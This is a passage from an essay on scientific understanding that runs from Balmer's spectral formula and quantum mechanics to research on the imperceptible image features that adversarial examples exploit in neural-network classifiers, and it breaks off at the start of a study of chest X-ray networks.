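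Ducheyne seems to be right about this, which helps answer the question about habit. Physicists came to understand the motions that gravity causes far better than Huygens had. Le Verrier could infer an unseen planet from irregularities in Uranus's orbit, which takes much more than familiarity. But physicists' understanding of gravity itself barely improved until 1915, even though fewer of them thought it needed explaining.

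Newton's theory is a weak precedent for concepts that people cannot comprehend, because its critics could state the law, teach it and calculate with it, and lacked only an explanation of its cause. Huygens wrote that he could hardly doubt that the planets gravitate towards the Sun according to the inverse-square law, which he called a new and remarkable property of gravity whose reason was well worth seeking. He admitted that he had never thought of it himself, partly because he still had Descartes's vortices in mind, but he had mastered it within three years of the Principia's publication.

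Einstein's explanation was much harder to reach, because it needed a geometry of curved spaces that Bernhard Riemann did not present until 1854. Newton and Huygens lacked the concepts to state it, and no amount of thought about fluids and collisions would have led them to it. It was opaque to them because it was unfamiliar, and physics students now learn it at university.

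## From Balmer's formula to quantum mechanics

When an electric current passes through a glass tube of hydrogen, the gas glows, and a prism splits the glow into coloured lines. Four are easy to see: one red, one blue-green and two violet. By the 1880s physicists had measured their wavelengths very precisely, but nobody knew why hydrogen emitted these particular wavelengths. Many investigators had looked for simple ratios between them, like those between the overtones of a musical instrument. According to MacTutor, a website on the history of mathematics, Arthur Schuster showed in 1881 that this approach was inadequate.

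### A formula from four lines

Johann Jakob Balmer, a schoolteacher in Basel, found a better pattern in 1885. He noticed that he could get all four wavelengths by multiplying a single number, 364.56 nanometres (billionths of a metre), by 9/5, 4/3, 25/21 and 9/8. These fractions look irregular, but 4/3 is the same as 16/12 and 9/8 is the same as 36/32. Written that way, the top numbers are the squares of 3, 4, 5 and 6, and each bottom number is 4 less than the top one. So the rule is

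wavelength = 364.56 nm × n²/(n² − 4).

For n = 3, this gives 364.56 × 9/5 = 656.2 nm, the red line, and for n = 4, 364.56 × 16/12 = 486.1 nm, the blue-green line. The table compares the formula with measurements by Anders Ångström for the first four lines and by Hermann Vogel for the rest.

| n | Formula (nm) | Measured (nm) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 656.21 | 656.21 |
| 4 | 486.08 | 486.07 |
| 5 | 434.00 | 434.01 |
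| 6 | 410.13 | 410.12 |
| 7 | 396.97 | 396.9 |
| 8 | 388.86 | 388.7 |
| 9 | 383.50 | 383.4 |
| 10 | 379.75 | 379.5 |
| 11 | 377.02 | 376.9 |

Balmer built the formula from only the first four lines. It gave a fifth line that he had never heard of, and he supposed that either the conditions for producing it were rare or the formula did not hold generally. Eduard Hagenbach, a physicist in Basel, then told him that Vogel and William Huggins had already measured several more lines, some of them in the light of white stars. Balmer had not used these lines, so the formula's values for them count as predictions.

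Balmer's attempt to extend the formula was less successful. He suggested replacing the 4 with other square numbers while keeping 364.56 unchanged. With 9, the formula predicts a line at 833 nm for n = 4, but hydrogen has no such line. Balmer had found a very accurate rule without knowing which parts would apply to new cases.

### Rydberg's constant and Bohr's atom

The Swedish physicist Johannes Rydberg found the right extension in 1888. He worked with one divided by the wavelength, which is the number of waves that fit into a metre, and wrote

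1/wavelength = R(1/m² − 1/n²),

where m and n are whole numbers, n is larger than m, and R is about 10.97 million per metre. Setting m = 2 gives Balmer's formula. Setting m = 1 puts the first line at about 121.5 nm, in the ultraviolet, where Theodore Lyman found it in 1906. Setting m = 3 puts the first line at about 1,875 nm, in the infrared, where Friedrich Paschen found it in 1908.

Rydberg used the same constant, with small corrections to the whole numbers, for the spectra of sodium and similar metals. In 1908 Walther Ritz generalised the pattern further. Each line in an element's spectrum corresponds to the difference between two terms, so physicists could add or subtract the frequencies of known lines to find others. In hydrogen, for example, subtracting the frequency of Lyman's first line from that of his second gives the frequency of Balmer's red line. The terms were therefore already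 a kind of concept, although nobody knew what they represented physically.

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr supplied an answer in 1913. He pictured the hydrogen atom as one electron circling a nucleus, held in orbit by electrical attraction:

e²/(4πε₀r²) = mₑv²/r,

where e is the electron's charge, mₑ its mass, v its speed, r the radius of the orbit and ε₀ a constant that sets the strength of electrical forces. He then assumed that only certain orbits are possible, namely those in which mₑvr is a whole number n times h/2π. Here h is Planck's constant, which Max Planck had introduced in 1900 to explain the light from hot bodies. Together these two equations fix the energy of each orbit:

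Eₙ = −mₑe⁴/(8ε₀²h²n²), or −13.6/n² electronvolts.

Finally, Bohr assumed that an electron emits light when it drops from one orbit to another, and that the light's frequency is the energy the electron loses divided by h. An electron dropping from the third orbit to the second loses 3.40 − 1.51 = 1.89 electronvolts, so it emits light with a wavelength of 656 nm. The previously unexplained terms were energies, and Rydberg's constant was mₑe⁴/(8ε₀²h³c), where c is the speed of light. Bohr's calculated value was within about 6 per cent of the measured constant, which was within the uncertainty from the values of e, mₑ and h then available.

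Bohr's account also corrected a mistake the formula had encouraged. In 1896 Edward Pickering had reported lines from a star that fitted the hydrogen pattern if n could be a half-integer such as 2½, so astronomers attributed them to hydrogen. Bohr argued that they came from helium atoms that had lost one of their two electrons. Doubling the charge of the nucleus multiplies R by 4, which turns the half-integers into whole numbers. Alfred Fowler objected that the measured ratio was 4.0016. Bohr replied that the nucleus also moves slightly, and that helium's heavier nucleus moves less than hydrogen's. This makes the ratio 4.00163, which could not have been derived from Rydberg's formula alone.

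The formula had worked for 28 years without an explanation. Balmer could not have found one in 1885, because J. J. Thomson did not identify the electron until 1897 and Ernest Rutherford did not propose the nucleus until 1911. Balmer died in 1898, as the Linda Hall Library notes, and never learned what his formula meant. Even Bohr's explanation was incomplete. According to the physics of the time, a circling electron should radiate constantly and spiral into the nucleus, and Bohr simply assumed that it did not. His method also failed for ordinary helium, which has two electrons.

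### A planetary rule that failed

An accurate numerical pattern is not always worth trusting, as astronomers had learned before Balmer published his formula. In 1766 the German astronomer Johann Titius published a rule for the planets' distances from the Sun, which Johann Bode made famous from 1772. In units of the Earth's distance, the rule gives 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ᵏ, with k = 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, and so on. For Mercury, it gives 0.4 alone.

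| Body | Rule | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.4 | 0.39 |
| Venus | 0.7 | 0.72 |
| Earth | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.6 | 1.52 |
| Ceres (found 1801) | 2.8 | 2.77 |
| Jupiter | 5.2 | 5.20 |
| Saturn | 10.0 | 9.58 |
| Uranus (found 1781) | 19.6 | 19.2 |
| Neptune (found 1846) | 38.8 | 30.1 |

William Herschel discovered Uranus by accident, almost exactly where the Titius–Bode rule would put the next planet. Bode then urged astronomers to look for a body in the gap between Mars and Jupiter, and Giuseppe Piazzi found Ceres there. But the discovery of Neptune, which strongly supported Newton's theory, counted heavily against the rule, which had placed the planet 29 per cent too far out.

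It is hard to say how anyone could have told the two formulas apart beforehand. Judging them by their new predictions would have favored the planetary rule, which anticipated bodies that nobody had seen, whereas other people had already measured the lines that Balmer's formula predicted. Someone in 1801 who followed Whewell's advice to trust theories that predict surprising results would have had good reason to trust the planetary rule.

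Precision is a better guide. Balmer's formula matched the lines he had started from to within 1 part in 40,000 and the new ones to within 1 part in 1,000, while the planetary rule was off by nearly 5 per cent for Mars. Comparing the number of choices with the number of facts also helps. Titius chose 0.4, 0.3 and the doubling to fit six planets, and still needed an empty place in the sequence and special treatment for Mercury, which would be at 0.55 if the pattern continued inwards from Venus. Balmer chose the form of his equation and one constant, and the formula fitted nine lines without exceptions. Physicists could also keep testing it on more lines, whereas astronomers had to wait decades for another planet.

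Statisticians have found the planetary rule difficult to judge even in hindsight. Hayes and Tremaine (1997), in *Fitting random stable solar systems to Titius-Bode laws*, describe two estimates that differ widely. In 1969 I. J. Good calculated that the evidence favoured a real law over chance by a factor of between 300 and 700. Two years later Bradley Efron assumed that the gaps between planets would always grow with distance even by chance, and the odds in favour of a real law fell to 8 to 5.

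Hayes and Tremaine tried a more physical test. They generated random systems of nine planets, threw out those whose planets were too close together to be stable, and fitted a rule of the Titius–Bode type to the rest. Our solar system fitted about as well as the random ones did. It fitted much better only when they allowed an empty place and ignored up to three planets, exceptions that astronomers had originally chosen to suit our system. They concluded that the rule shows only that stable planetary systems tend to be regularly spaced. This seems the most plausible explanation of the rule's early success, since a loose regularity can produce good guesses for a while without an exact law behind it.

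### Tables or waves

Ritz's terms became the starting point for quantum mechanics. In 1925 the German physicist Werner Heisenberg gave up trying to calculate electrons' orbits, which nobody had observed, and looked for a theory of quantities that experiments could measure, such as the frequency and brightness of spectral lines. Each line comes from a jump between two energy levels, so he replaced the electron's position with a table of numbers, with one entry for every pair of levels.

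Multiplying two such tables takes some care. Going from level m to level k and then from k to n amounts to a jump from m to n, so each entry in the product is a sum over all the intermediate levels:

(XY)ₘₙ = Xₘ₁Y₁ₙ + Xₘ₂Y₂ₙ + Xₘ₃Y₃ₙ + …

Max Born recognised these tables as matrices, which mathematicians already knew how to handle. The order in which matrices are multiplied can affect the result. Born and Pascual Jordan showed that an electron's position x and momentum p satisfy xp − px = ih/2π, where i is the square root of −1. Within months, Wolfgang Pauli derived Balmer's formula from this theory without using electron orbits.

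The Austrian physicist Erwin Schrödinger published a very different theory in 1926. He described the electron by a wave, written ψ, that obeys an equation much like those for sound or vibrating strings. A guitar string, fixed at both ends, can vibrate only in a whole number of loops. Similarly, an electron wave held by a nucleus can take only certain forms, and their energies are −13.6/n² electronvolts. The whole numbers, which Bohr had to assume, follow from Schrödinger's equation.

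Schrödinger soon showed that the two theories gave the same results, but he and Heisenberg disagreed bitterly about which was better physics. Schrödinger said the matrix theory repelled him because its algebra was difficult and it offered nothing to visualise. He thought physicists could not understand atoms without picturing processes in space and time. Heisenberg told Pauli in a letter that he found the physical side of Schrödinger's theory disgusting and Schrödinger's claims about visualisability rubbish.

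Schrödinger's waves were easier to use, because most physicists had learned about vibrations as students and few had met matrices. But the waves could not be pictured as ripples in ordinary space when there was more than one electron, because the wave for two electrons needs six dimensions, three for each. Later in 1926, Born proposed that the square of the wave's size gives only the probability of finding the electrons in particular places, and physicists adopted his rule.

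In 1927 Heisenberg offered a new account of visualisability. He argued that a theory is visualisable if physicists can see its experimental consequences qualitatively in all simple cases and it contains no contradictions. De Regt and Dieks's criterion of intelligibility closely resembles this. As with Newton's gravity, physicists had changed what they required of an intelligible theory, though Heisenberg did so openly and within two years of proposing his own theory.

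### How precise the predictions are now

The electron behaves like a tiny magnet, and physicists use the strength of this magnet for their most precise test of quantum theory. In natural units, Paul Dirac's equation of 1928 makes the strength exactly 1. Quantum electrodynamics, the quantum theory of light and charged particles, adds a small correction:

a = ½(α/π) − 0.328(α/π)² + …

Here α is the fine-structure constant, about 1/137.036, which measures the strength of electromagnetism. The first term gives 0.00116141, and the second brings the total to 0.00115964.

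Experimenters measure the correction by holding a single electron in a trap for months at a temperature so low that it stays in its lowest energy states (Gabrielse and Venanzoni, *Measured Lepton Magnetic Moments*, 2025). The result is 0.00115965218059, with an uncertainty of 13 in the last two digits. The latest theoretical value is 0.00115965218023, with an uncertainty of 9 (*Lepton Magnetic Moments*, 2026). The two values differ by about 3 parts in 10 billion, which is 2.3 times their combined uncertainty. Physicists do not normally treat a gap of that size as a conflict.

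This comparison depends on the value of α, and its two best measurements disagree. Experimenters obtain α from the speed at which an atom recoils when it absorbs light. A 2018 experiment with caesium gave 1/137.035999046, while a 2020 experiment with rubidium, on which the latest comparison relies, gave 1/137.035999206. The difference is more than five times the uncertainty. Gabrielse and Venanzoni therefore say only that theory and experiment agree on the strength of the whole magnet to about 0.7 parts in a trillion. The *Technical Proposal for the Atom Interferometer CERN Experiment (AICE) Facility* (2026) includes new measurements with strontium and ytterbium that could help find the source of the conflict. *Fundamental physics with quantum sensors in space* (2026) describes another method intended for use in orbit.

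The calculation is also opaque because of its size. The fifth term of the series alone combines 12,672 Feynman diagrams, each representing an integral with up to 20 dimensions. Physicists understand what each diagram contributes and how to compute it, but nobody can survey them all. They trust the total partly because they have checked separate calculations against one another. A physics student can still work out the first two terms on a pocket calculator and see roughly what the answer has to be.

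### What physicists think the theory describes

Physicists still disagree about what quantum mechanics implies about the world. For the theory's centenary, *Nature* surveyed researchers whose recent papers involved quantum mechanics and attendees of an anniversary meeting on Heligoland. Gizmodo's *After 100 Years of Quantum Mechanics, Physicists Still Can’t Agree on Anything* reports that 1,101 (7 per cent) of the 15,582 people contacted replied. Those who cared most about the subject may have been the most likely to reply, so the percentages are only a rough guide to the views of physicists in general.

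*What does quantum mechanics say about reality?* (Gibney, 2025) reports the survey results. The most popular view, with 36 per cent, was the Copenhagen interpretation, which derives from Bohr and Heisenberg and holds that a particle has definite properties only when someone measures it. Another 17 per cent favoured views in which quantum mechanics describes only people's information about the world. The many-worlds interpretation, in which every possible outcome of a measurement happens in some branch of reality, got 15 per cent. A further 7 per cent chose David Bohm's theory, in which particles always have definite positions and a wave guides them. Only 24 per cent of respondents thought their favoured interpretation was correct. Others regarded it as merely adequate, or as a tool useful in some circumstances.

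Respondents also disagreed about Schrödinger's wave. It was a useful tool to 47 per cent, while 36 per cent said it represents something real and 8 per cent said it describes subjective beliefs about the results of experiments. *Nature* also asked about an experiment in which electrons pass through a screen with two slits and form a pattern typical of waves. When asked whether an unobserved electron goes through both slits, 31 per cent said yes, 14 per cent said no and 48 per cent said the question was meaningless.

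### Whether anyone understands quantum mechanics

In a 1964 lecture the physicist Richard Feynman said, "I think I can safely say that nobody understands quantum mechanics." The survey might seem to support him, because we would usually doubt that experts understood a subject if they disagreed this much about its basics. Gibney also found that some people who chose the same interpretation gave conflicting answers to the follow-up questions. Renato Renner, a physicist at ETH Zurich, took this as a sign that many researchers use the theory without thinking deeply about what it means.

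One reply is that physicists can reason with quantum mechanics very well and disagree only about what it depicts. For example, they can explain why atoms do not collapse. Confining an electron to a smaller space makes its momentum more uncertain, so it tends to move faster. As the atom's radius r shrinks, the energy of this motion grows roughly as 1/r², while the energy that electrical attraction releases grows only as 1/r. Below a certain size, shrinking the atom would take more energy than it released. A physicist can see this without solving Schrödinger's equation, and can use the same reasoning to predict that electrons trapped in a smaller crystal will emit bluer light. This reasoning easily passes de Regt's test, and it does not depend on whether the physicist believes in many worlds or only one.

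The reply shows that Feynman's remark is false if understanding means being able to use a theory on new questions, but physicists may still lack another kind of understanding. Hempel would accept a deduction of Balmer's formula from Schrödinger's equation as an explanation, but Salmon wanted explanations to identify causes, and physicists do not agree on what is happening in the atom when it emits light. An instrumentalist, who regards theories only as tools for prediction, would not mind this gap. Most of the respondents seemed to mind, since 86 per cent thought attempts to interpret the mathematics in a physical or intuitive way were valuable.

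The century of disagreement could have causes other than the missing account being impossible for humans to understand. Three-quarters of the respondents expected a more complete theory to replace quantum mechanics one day. That theory might bring concepts that settle the dispute, much as Bohr's energy levels explained Balmer's lines. Robert Spekkens, a physicist at the Perimeter Institute in Canada, told *Nature* that people would recognize the correct interpretation because it would be more coherent than any before it. The physicist Anton Zeilinger believes instead that quantum states describe information and that there is no quantum world behind them. If he is right, the world Schrödinger wanted to picture does not exist.

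## Image features that neural networks detect and people do not

Balmer, Newton and the Babylonian astronomers could write down the rules they used. The weights of a neural network that sorts photographs also amount to a rule, but reading them does not reveal which patterns the network relies on. People never notice some of these patterns. The main evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for people to see that still alter a network's answer.

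### Changes nobody can see

*Malevolent Machine Learning*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how Christian Szegedy and colleagues at Google altered a photograph of a yellow school bus in 2013 so slightly that people could not see the difference, but a network classified it as an ostrich. The philosopher Cameron Buckner reprints a later example in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), in which a network classified an altered picture of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence.

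Researchers make such images with the procedure used to train the network, but they adjust the pixels and hold the weights fixed. They calculate how the output would change if each pixel were slightly brighter or darker, then brighten or darken each one slightly, whichever favours the wrong answer. They repeat this while keeping the picture within a set distance of the original.

Tiny changes to an image can add up to a large effect on a neural network because there are so many of them. A photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values for each pixel, consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose a unit in the network multiplies each number by a weight of either 0.05 or −0.05 and adds up the results. Changing every number by 0.009 changes each product by 0.00045. If each number is randomly raised or lowered, the changes mostly cancel out, and the total typically moves by about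 0.025. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the total rises by 3,072 × 0.00045, or 1.38.

An image altered to mislead one network often misleads others as well, even those with a different design and different training data. This surprised researchers, who had expected each network to have its own weaknesses. It suggested that the networks had learned something in common.

### Training a network on wrong labels

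Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks share these weaknesses because they all pick up real but fragile patterns in the images. They defined a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. Suppose the task is to tell dogs from cats, and let y be +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat. A feature is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average, which means that it tends to be high for dogs and low for cats. It is also robust if the average stays positive when an adversary adds the worst possible small change δ to every image:

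average of [minimum over δ of y × f(x + δ)] > 0.

A useful feature is non-robust if small changes to the image can reverse its correlation with the label. Andrew Ilyas told Communications of the ACM that a floppy ear still indicates a dog after small changes to its pixels, whereas a very faint pattern might indicate the class but be easy to hide.

To test whether such features exist, the researchers used small photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and larger photographs from ImageNet, which they grouped into nine classes such as dogs, birds and insects. They trained a network in the ordinary way. Then, for each training image, they chose a new class, altered the image until the network assigned it to that class, and changed the label to match. For CIFAR-10, the limit on the alterations was equivalent to changing each of the 3,072 numbers in an image by 0.009. To a person, the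 result looked like an ordinary photograph with the wrong label.

In one version, the researchers picked the new classes at random. In the other, they always used the next class on the list, so every dog was labelled "frog" and every truck "aeroplane". They then trained a new network on only the altered images and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Accuracy on ImageNet subset (%) |
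|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered images, labels moved to the next class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. If the network in the last row had learned from its labels to classify dog-shaped things as frogs, it would have got almost every ordinary photograph wrong. The alterations must therefore have contained something that also occurs in ordinary photographs of frogs, even though people see only a dog in the altered images.

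### Removing the fragile features

In the second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features. They began with adversarial training, which replaces each training image with the most misleading version that small changes can produce. This forces the network to rely on features that survive such changes.

For each CIFAR-10 image, the researchers then took another image at random and altered it until the last internal layer of the adversarially trained network gave nearly the same numbers for both. They gave the altered image the label of the image it was made to match. Features that this network did not use still came from the random image, so they had no connection with the label. As a control, the researchers built a second set in the same way from an ordinary network. They trained new networks on each set by the ordinary method and then attacked them with small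 changes to the input images.

| Training | Ordinary test images (%) | Weaker attack (%) | Stronger attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |
| Ordinary training, images built from the adversarially trained network | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Ordinary training, images built from the ordinary network | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

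The third network encountered no attacks during training, yet it resisted the weaker attack about half the time. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that a network's vulnerability depends partly on its training data. The amount of accuracy that non-robust features contribute is harder to determine. The third network did 10 points worse than the first on ordinary photographs, but the control did nearly 8 points worse, so most of the loss probably came from the way the researchers built the images. Adversarial training on the original images lowered accuracy by 4.5 points, which is a better estimate of what the non-robust features contribute.

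The researchers also trained five network designs on the images with shifted labels. The better a design learned from these images, the more often it made mistakes on images altered to mislead the original network. Their theory predicts this because networks that learn the same fragile patterns should be vulnerable to the same alterations.

### Replies to the experiments

The online journal *Distill* published several replies. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are unaltered. Wallace briefly trained a network on CIFAR-10, until it classified 63.1 per cent of the test images correctly. The network then labelled the 50,000 training images, and Wallace kept only the 18,768 it mislabelled. A new network trained only on these images and their wrong labels classified 49.7 per cent of the ordinary test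 images correctly.

Wallace attributed this to information leaking from the first network to the second through the labels. In a stranger case, a network trained to recognise handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothes as digits, so a dress might be labelled "8". A second network, trained only on the clothes labelled this way, then correctly identified 91 per cent of real handwritten digits.

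Ilyas and colleagues replied that the leaked information consisted of features. For example, the first network might associate green backgrounds with frogs and label a horse on grass as a frog, and the second would then learn the same association. This is a good answer, but the example shows that learning from wrong labels does not always require invisible features, since anyone can see a green background. The version with shifted labels is stronger evidence for invisible features. Its visible content consistently suggested the wrong class, so whatever helped the second network must have been in the alterations.

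The experiment with random labels is weaker evidence than the one with shifted labels. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, calculated that faint traces of ordinary, robust features could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the accuracy with random labels, but found no such traces with shifted labels. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that did not mislead other networks and from which a new network could learn nothing useful. Some adversarial examples therefore exploit quirks of a single network, as Ilyas and colleagues accept.

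Goh also asked what useful non-robust features might look like. For a feature that is a weighted sum of pixels, Goh's *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019) derives the formula

usefulness under attack = ordinary usefulness − ε × sensitivity,

where ε is the size of the attack. Take a feature with a usefulness of 0.3 and an attack of size 0.5. If the feature's sensitivity is 0.2, its usefulness falls only to 0.2. If its sensitivity is 1, its usefulness falls to −0.2, so it now suggests the wrong class.

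Goh constructed two types of non-robust feature from photographs of trucks and frogs. An *ensemble* adds together many fragile patterns that are each almost useless alone but useful in combination. A *containment* mixes a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one. It counts as non-robust under the definition, but all its predictive value comes from the robust part.

Containments cannot explain the result with shifted labels. The alterations would have reversed only the useless part of each containment and left the useful part attached to the wrong class, so the new network would have failed on ordinary photographs. Ensembles could still explain it. An ensemble would be hard for people to understand mainly because of the number of patterns in it, each of which could be quite simple.

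The psychologists Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone raised a different challenge by testing whether people find these images meaningless. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), they showed people adversarial images and asked them to guess which label a computer had chosen. With two labels to choose from, people picked the computer's about three-quarters of the time. According to Buckner, Zhou and Firestone suggested that the networks capture what things look like to people but cannot distinguish what something looks like from what it is, as a person can when saying that a cloud looks like a dog.

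Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that the agreement was weaker and depended heavily on which images and labels the experimenters used. Most of the images were also patterns that people could see, such as the stripes and textures that networks classify as familiar objects, so the results provide little evidence about the invisible changes that Ilyas and colleagues used.

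### Testing the features elsewhere

If non-robust features capture something important about frogs or dogs, they should also be useful to networks that learn in other ways. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested this with three training methods that do not use labels. In one, the network learns to match two versions of the same picture. In another it fills in missing patches, and in the third it removes random noise. After each kind of training, the researchers measured how well the network's internal representations could be used to sort images into classes.

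Li and colleagues compared how accurate each training method was with robust features, non-robust features and ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10, robust features gave at least 79 per cent of the accuracy achieved on ordinary photographs with every method, while non-robust features gave as little as 31 per cent. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts peculiar to one way of training. This seems right about how general the features are, but the original finding that they predict the labels of new photographs still stands.

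Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, found similar evidence when they adapted networks trained on ImageNet to new sets of images. The adversarially trained networks were less accurate than standard ones on ImageNet but usually did better on the new tasks.

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated the experiment with random wrong labels on five sets of medical images. A network that could learn only from non-robust features reached 59 per cent accuracy on microscope images of tissue, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. Such a network reached 82 per cent on chest X-rays of children with and without pneumonia, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

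The researchers then blurred the test images, changed their contrast or degraded them in other ways. An ordinary network's accuracy on the tissue images fell from 89 to 25 per cent. An adversarially trained network started lower, at 76 per cent, but fell only to 46 per cent. Mouton and colleagues suggest that the better choice depends on where a hospital will use the network. They used small images and artificial damage, so the difference could be larger or smaller across real hospitals.

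### Competing explanations in 2025 and 2026

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, note that no explanation of why adversarial examples exist is widely accepted. They favour one based on *superposition*, which occurs when a network uses fewer numbers than the features it represents. For example, one common design uses 512 numbers to distinguish 1,000 classes. The features have to overlap, so activating one slightly activates others.

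Only a few features are active in an ordinary photograph, so the overlaps have little effect, but an attacker can exploit many of them at once. If 200 unrelated features each overlap with "ostrich" by 0.1, and the attacker raises each of them by 0.05, the network's reading for "ostrich" rises by 200 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 1. The changes look like noise to people because they combine small amounts of many unrelated features.

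Gorton and Lewis found that small artificial networks became more vulnerable as superposition increased, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. In a realistic image network they could test only the second finding, and only indirectly. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues calculated the best attack on small networks from the overlaps between their features, and actual attacks closely matched it. Attacks on one network worked on another, separately trained network 98 per cent of the time when the two arranged their features alike, but only 5 per cent of the time when they arranged them differently. Stevinson and colleagues think superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability but is not the only cause.

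Gorton and Lewis use superposition to offer another explanation of the experiment with wrong labels. They suggest that the alterations activate combinations of features that are themselves useful, and that a new network can learn these combinations. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) had already argued that non-robust features rely on the same patterns as robust ones. If so, the alterations may be a scrambled form of familiar patterns rather than evidence of a hidden property of frogs.

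*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that use non-robust features from those that do not, such as Nakkiran's. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) argues that non-robust features cannot fully explain adversarial examples, because adversarially trained networks not only ignore particular features but also allow far fewer independent ways of varying an image without changing its class. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that non-robust features can mislead ordinary networks on unaltered photographs, including some that adversarially trained networks classify correctly.

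None of these papers overturns the result with shifted labels. Networks predict the classes of new photographs using patterns that people cannot see, but it is still unclear whether those patterns belong to the things in the photographs or to the way networks process them.

### Green, grue and the choice of categories

Buckner treats this as a new form of an old philosophical problem. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green before some future time t and blue after it. Every emerald examined so far supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. The two statements imply different colors after t. Everyone expects emeralds to be green then, but it is hard to say why.

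Goodman argued that "grue" seems artificial only to people who start with "green" and "blue", and so have to mention a time to define it. Someone brought up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue before t and green after it) would define "green" as grue before t and bleen after it, and would find "green" artificial. Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" only because they have long used it successfully.

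In 1969, W. V. Quine argued that people find some similarities more natural than others because their ancestors survived by noticing similarities that held up in new cases. An animal that grouped berries in a way that soon stopped working would have left fewer descendants. This evolutionary argument gives people some reason to trust the categories that come naturally to them.

Buckner points out that Quine's argument does not show that other categories are worse. People evolved to find food and avoid predators, not to understand protein chemistry or particle physics. Quine himself expected mature sciences to gradually abandon the inborn sense of similarity. Networks might therefore give science a different starting point, with features that no human would have chosen. Buckner thinks a pragmatist like Quine should accept these features if they improve prediction and control, although explanations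 that use them might never give people a feeling of understanding.

Accurate predictions on new photographs do not entirely remove Goodman's worry, because the new photographs usually come from the same collection as the old ones. Mouton and colleagues studied features that worked on new images of the same kind but mostly failed when the images were blurred or their contrast was changed. In this respect the features were rather like grue, which fits all the evidence until conditions change.

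### Artefacts as a third possibility

Buckner argues that the patterns in adversarial examples could be artefacts, a third possibility beyond the real signals or random noise that early discussions assumed. Artefacts are regular patterns produced when an instrument or method interacts with the world. In a photograph with lens flare, for example, the bright spots indicate where the Sun was, although there were no such spots in the sky.

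Artefacts can predict things very reliably. Buckner used to cycle through a forest in Germany where sunlight flickering between the trees would set off a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of vision. Buckner had no visual migraines anywhere else in Germany, so the aura perfectly predicted being in that forest, even though it was not a feature of the forest.

The value of an artefact depends on whether people know its cause. A train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, because the motion squeezes the sound waves in front of the train and stretches those behind it. A listener who did not know about this Doppler shift might think the driver had changed the note. Meteorologists use the same effect in radar to measure how fast rain is moving.

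A mathematical example is the Gibbs overshoot. Suppose a signal jumps suddenly from −1 to 1, and an engineer approximates it with a sum of smooth waves:

(4/π) × (sin x + sin 3x/3 + sin 5x/5 + …).

With five waves, the sum overshoots to 1.18 at 18 degrees after the jump. With 125 waves, it still reaches 1.18, but less than one degree after the jump. Adding waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump but barely lowers it. The overshoot therefore shows accurately where the jump is but gives a wrong value for the signal there. It might help an engineer time a heartbeat, but an engineer measuring the heart's voltage would have to remove it.

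But Buckner also warns against dismissing a pattern as an artefact just because people cannot see it. Many birds have four types of colour-sensing cell, while most people have three. A patch of plumage that looks dull to us may be vivid to a bird and help it choose a mate. Anyone who dismissed the extra colours as errors in the bird's vision would misunderstand its behaviour.

Blue tits show that people can comprehend a pattern they cannot see. Males and females look much alike to people, but in the 1990s biologists with instruments that measure ultraviolet light found that males' crowns reflect more of it than females' do. Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as incomprehensible to humans, but their experiments show only that people do not notice them.

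Buckner proposes sorting a network's features in three stages. The first separates features that predict reliably from those that do not. The second separates the predictive features people can understand from those they cannot. The third divides the features people cannot understand into artefacts and real patterns in the data that only a machine detects. To tell artefacts from real patterns, researchers can check whether very different methods find the same feature, learn which network designs produce it, or test whether changing it changes anything else in the world. Li and colleagues found that other training methods made little use of non-robust features, which counts against those features on the first of these checks.

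### A network that recognised the hospital

Medical images suit this sorting because doctors can compare a network's predictions with facts about the patient. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech and colleagues describe networks trained on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland. They report accuracy as an AUC, which is the chance that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia than to one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect network gives 1.

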